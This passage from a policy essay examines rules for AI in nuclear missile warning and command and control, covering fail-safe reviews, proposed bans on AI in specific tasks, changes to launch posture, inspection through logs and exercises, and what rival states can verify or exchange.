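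Someone also needs to re-examine the conditions as the system changes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that consider AI. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. According to Su and colleagues, the United States conducted one in 2022.

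Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgment was central, and that engineers could test a technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may have made all three assumptions false. It also wants reviewers to examine intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, as well as nuclear command and control. However, periodic reviews can't keep up with a model that its supplier retrains every month, so a new model or data source should trigger a smaller review immediately.

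Even perfect compliance with these conditions would not guarantee a good decision. Participants in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the survey experiment about a war with Iran, received clear casualty figures and no false information. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) reports the results. When each group saw only one nuclear option, 31.6 percent of one group supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 percent of another supported a strike that would kill two million. When participants saw both options, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using either one rose to 40 percent.

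A twentyfold difference in deaths hardly affected people who had nothing to compare it with. Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI's information more accurate won't ensure that leaders give enough weight to the suffering it describes. This is a good objection to relying on conditions alone, but the conditions are worth keeping because a leader who thinks clearly can still start a war if the report is false. The objection does mean that the conditions should also cover how software presents the options, including the option to wait.

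### Keeping AI out of named tasks

With a ban, no one has to decide whether safeguards are good enough. A ban is also easier to audit, since checking whether a model is connected to a task is simpler than judging whether an officer's view is well informed. Existing proposals differ on which tasks the ban should cover.

| Who | What they would ban or limit |
|---|---|
| Senate Armed Services Committee, July 2026 | AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |
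| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand | AI in nuclear targeting as well, which the committee left out |
| Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, 2025 | Legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control |
| Su and colleagues | Autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as a drone that carries a nuclear weapon |
| 89 percent of the practitioners surveyed | AI controlling NC3 autonomously |

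Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report what happened in the committee, and Horowitz mentions the Global Commission's proposal. Su and colleagues believe that no autonomous nuclear system is operating yet, which would make a ban easier to accept now than later. They warn that a ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling a vehicle conventional.

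None of these proposals distinguishes between the steps of missile warning. A targeting ban covers decisions about where weapons would go, but not the judgment of whether an attack is under way. The survey's word "autonomously" leaves room for AI that only advises, and respondents were more divided on that. Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, half thought the risks of putting AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, 21 percent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views.

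Some survey respondents would trust programs whose reasoning they can trace but not generative AI, such as a chatbot, because officers have no time to check everything it produces. Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging an adversary's intent because there is no clear truth to check its answer against. For a drafter who wants a ban inside the warning chain, these views together suggest banning the use of generative AI to write or summarise any part of an attack assessment, and the use of any learned model to give the verdict that an attack is under way. Models could still filter tracks and look for faulty sensors. The first ban would keep out reports written with a chatbot's help, like the one about the Chinese ship.

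The most common difficulty with such bans is defining AI. Horowitz describes the "AI effect", in which people call a task AI until computers can do it well and then call it ordinary software, as happened with chess. A contractor could relabel a banned product in the same way. A definition can also be too broad. Lin points out that a word processor's suggestions are also AI, and nobody wants to ban those from a command's paperwork. A drafter can mostly avoid the problem by naming the task and describing how engineers made the program. For example, a ban on "any program whose internal weights come from training on data" is much harder to evade than a ban on "AI".

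A ban could also keep out a tool that would have prevented a disaster. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents, and only later about as much as it deserves. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. A ban that makes sense while people trust AI too much could do similar harm once the technology has improved.

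This objection is weak at present for the attack verdict, because engineers have no real nuclear attacks on which to show that a learned model judges better than an officer. Horowitz also accepts that slightly too little trust in a good missile-detection program might be useful, because it protects against automation bias. It is sensible to set a date on which the government must review the evidence, and to keep the ban if there is no new evidence.

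### Depending less on the warning

The rules discussed so far try to improve the warning or the way people handle it, while a change of posture would reduce the harm from a wrong warning. A government could give up launching on warning, or it could retire the missiles that create the pressure to launch early. Lin considers it obvious that retiring silo-based missiles would reduce the risk from mistaken warnings, but takes no position on whether the United States should do so. Lin refers readers to a 2021 article by Garrett Hinck and Pranay Vaddi that makes the case for moving away from these missiles. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for a delayed response is a milder change, because it would keep the missiles.

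This approach has the widest coverage, since it works whether the error came from a faulty chip, sunlight on clouds or a chatbot. It also doesn't require anyone to define AI or prove that a program is reliable. In the survey, 62 percent of those who answered the nuclear questions put automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks, and the same share chose erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations. A leader who can wait is under less time pressure and has more chance to discover an error. However, the survey's nuclear findings don't cover launch on warning, so they can't show whether these practitioners would support a change.

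Horowitz's argument about retaliation suggests a further benefit. AI is fast and doesn't tire, but it is somewhat less reliable. A state that is sure its weapons would survive a first strike gains little from the speed, so it has no reason to accept the lower reliability. Horowitz suggests this may be why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear functions. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting because they feel more vulnerable.

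Suppose a state has 40 mobile missile launchers and expects an attacker to find half of them, leaving 20. If AI-assisted surveillance lets the attacker find 90 percent, only four survive, and the state has a much stronger reason to automate its warning system and to launch early. AI that helps one country find weapons can therefore make AI warning systems in another country more dangerous. Horowitz doubts that such surveillance will work well soon, because launchers move before a strike arrives and tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors.

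Russia is an awkward case for this theory. It has a large nuclear arsenal but has shown interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Horowitz explains this by Russia's weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to disprove if a second kind of insecurity can be added when the first doesn't fit.

If a government keeps the ability to launch quickly but makes waiting its normal policy, it partly answers the objection that changing its posture would invite a first strike. But a policy is easier to reverse than the dismantling of a missile, and a president can abandon it during the crisis for which it was written. A change of posture also would not prevent a false report from leading to a conventional clash, such as an armed boarding of a Chinese ship, so the government would still need rules for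 the information its officers receive.

### Who can check the rule at home

Outsiders have examined nuclear warning systems before. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate, and Congress's auditor examined NORAD's computers. Both inquiries published findings that are still useful, although the system was secret.

Examining a learned model takes skills that governments often lack. Survey respondents complained that the US government can't independently test AI systems and has to rely on what suppliers tell it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. An inspection team would need both kinds of expertise, security clearances, and financial independence from the supplier. It should also report to someone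 outside the command it inspects.

Most of the evidence would come from logs. For each alert, a log should preserve the separate sensor readings, the software's version and verdict, the officer's first assessment, and the final decision, with the time of each. Inspectors don't have to read every entry. If officers skip the required comparison in a fraction *f* of alerts, the probability that a random sample of *n* alerts contains no violation is:

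(1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is 5 percent, a sample of 59 alerts has about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one violation. If *f* is 1 percent, inspectors need 299 alerts for the same chance. That is manageable for a ground station that detects several missiles every shift, but serious alarms are so rare that inspectors should examine all of them.

Random sampling is a poor way to check the events that the software has discarded. Suppose one discarded event in 10,000 is a real missile. Inspectors would have to examine about 30,000 discarded events to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the American filter removes 80 percent of 6,500 potential missile events a month, it would take nearly six months to discard that many. A better method is to start with launches known from other sources, such as announced space launches and missile tests, and check whether each one produced an alert.

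Inspectors also can't tell from logs whether an officer who recorded a comparison really made one. Exercises are a better check, particularly the unannounced tests that measure how many errors officers catch. Inspectors should choose the timing and the scenarios, because a command that writes its own test can make it easy.

Incident reports would cover what neither logs nor exercises reveal, such as an officer who almost released a false alert or a display that froze for a minute. NORAD kept no such records of computer faults before June 1980. People will report mistakes only if doing so doesn't end their careers. A rule could protect anyone who promptly reports an honest error and punish concealment.

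A legislature can demand the results and withhold money. In 2023, members of Congress introduced bills to forbid the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system, according to Su and colleagues. A similar clause could forbid spending on warning software that keeps no log or has not passed its tests. The government would put thresholds and sensor coverage in a classified report, but it could publish the number of inspections and violations and whether it had waived any part of the rule.

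These checks depend on institutions that some nuclear states don't have. Horowitz argues that autocratic leaders, who often distrust their own soldiers, may welcome algorithms because a launch would then depend on fewer people. Such a leader might see an officer who can reject the system's assessment as a threat. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a binding treaty, but recommend writing the same principles into national doctrine and military manuals if states can't agree on one. Doctrine and manuals may be the most anyone can expect from an autocracy, and outsiders would have little means of knowing whether its officers followed them.

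### What rivals can verify

During the Cold War, each superpower could use satellites to watch the other build submarines and missile silos and test missiles. Lin explains that this doesn't work for AI because software runs indoors, and even an inspector in the building can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it. A government that wanted to cheat could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. Lin concludes that agreements to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

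Even a cooperative inspection would prove little, because a state could show inspectors an approved program and replace it after they left, or connect a second program they never saw. Missile counts are easier to verify because building a hidden missile takes a factory and many months, while copying a program may take seconds.

Governments also have good reasons to keep warning systems secret. An adversary that knew the alert threshold could try to design an attack that stayed just below it. If it knew how the software combined radar and satellite data, it would know which signals to fake. Full openness could make both missed attacks and deliberate false alarms more likely.

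The form of the rule affects how much of this matters.

| Form of the rule | What inspectors at home could check | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | Launch procedures and drills | Almost nothing |
| Conditions for AI in warning | Logs, tests, officers' catch rates | Almost nothing |
| No AI in named tasks | Which programs are connected to which task | Very little, except for some weapons |
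| Ending launch on warning | War plans, orders and drills | Very little |
| Retiring silo-based missiles | Everything | A great deal, by satellite |

Retiring missiles is therefore the only measure in the table that a rival could confirm with much confidence, and it is among the hardest to agree on. A promise to keep a human in the final decision is the easiest to make, but a rival would have almost nothing to inspect to check that it was being kept.

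Lin's argument is strongest for AI that would help one state destroy another's weapons. A government that secretly broke a limit on tracking submarines could gain a military advantage. It would gain much less by breaking a rule about checking its own warnings, because a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. It might still cheat to save money or time, but each side has a reason to keep such a rule even if nobody verifies compliance. So a lack of verification is a much better argument against arms control for AI surveillance than against shared standards for warning.

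Practitioners seem to want something firmer than informal norms but short of a treaty. Among those who answered the survey's question on AI and nuclear arms control, 72 percent supported confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications and information exchanges that make accidental war less likely. Another option, prohibiting specific uses, had 62 percent support, and only 26 percent favoured relying on informal norms alone. But on a question put to all respondents about how to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, they rated international coordination lowest, well behind testing and technical safeguards.

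### What rivals can still exchange

Defining terms is the easiest place to begin because it reveals no secrets. Higgins suggests that nuclear powers publicly define their AI terms and state their policies on AI and nuclear weapons. They could start with "NC3", which Chinese and American officials use differently. A shared list of the steps in a warning, with each government marking where it requires a person, would be more informative than another general promise.

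States could also describe how they test software without giving the results, for example by saying whether they replay past false alarms, run new programs silently alongside old ones, and retest after every update. Horowitz warns that such exchanges might help a rival build more reliable and therefore more effective AI, which would make the United States cautious about them. That concern is serious for targeting software, but Americans are safer if Russian and Chinese missile-warning systems raise fewer false alarms. Horowitz compares the best candidates for sharing to permissive action links, coded locks that improve safety by preventing unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon but don't make the weapon more powerful. It is still unclear what the equivalent for AI would be.

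Telling a rival about false alarms could matter most in a crisis. A rival who saw American bomber crews start their engines in June 1980 would have had to guess the reason. In a short message, a state could say that its warning system had failed and that its forces had moved in response but were returning. It wouldn't have to identify the fault or the sensor. The recipient couldn't rely on the message alone, since a state preparing an attack might send one as cover, but it could compare the message with what the forces did next.

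Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement used notifications and information exchanges to reduce misunderstandings between ships, and Horowitz thinks it slightly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. A version for AI would encourage states to share information about autonomous systems in the field. It would be most useful in peacetime, because it is hard to convince a frightened adversary that something software did was an accident. States could add a duty to report false missile warnings.

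The messages would need a channel. Su and colleagues recount that Moscow and Washington have had a hotline since 1963 and agreed in 2013 to add a link for cyber incidents. They suggest similar lines for AI-related military operations and think one could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. A channel helps only if messages reach the right people. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not, so regular drills should check that messages get all the way to the warning centre.

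Official talks on these matters appear scarce. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of none among the major nuclear-armed states on putting human control into practice, though that doesn't rule out secret talks or later ones. In the spring of 2026, Horowitz described unofficial meetings of experts on AI safety and a continuing US-Chinese dialogue on incidents at sea, which an agreement about AI could build on. Experts at unofficial meetings can prepare definitions and draft messages, but only governments can promise to send the messages.

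A government can inspect its own warning centre without waiting for a rival. If it publishes its definitions and a summary of the results, other states can copy or question them.

An oversight requirement would have to set conditions on the use of AI in warning and ban the use of learned models to judge whether an attack is under way. It would also have to name independent inspectors and give them access to logs, unannounced exercises and incident reports. Finally, it would have to commit the government to offering its rivals shared definitions, descriptions of its testing and prompt notice of false alarms, and to complying whether or not they do.
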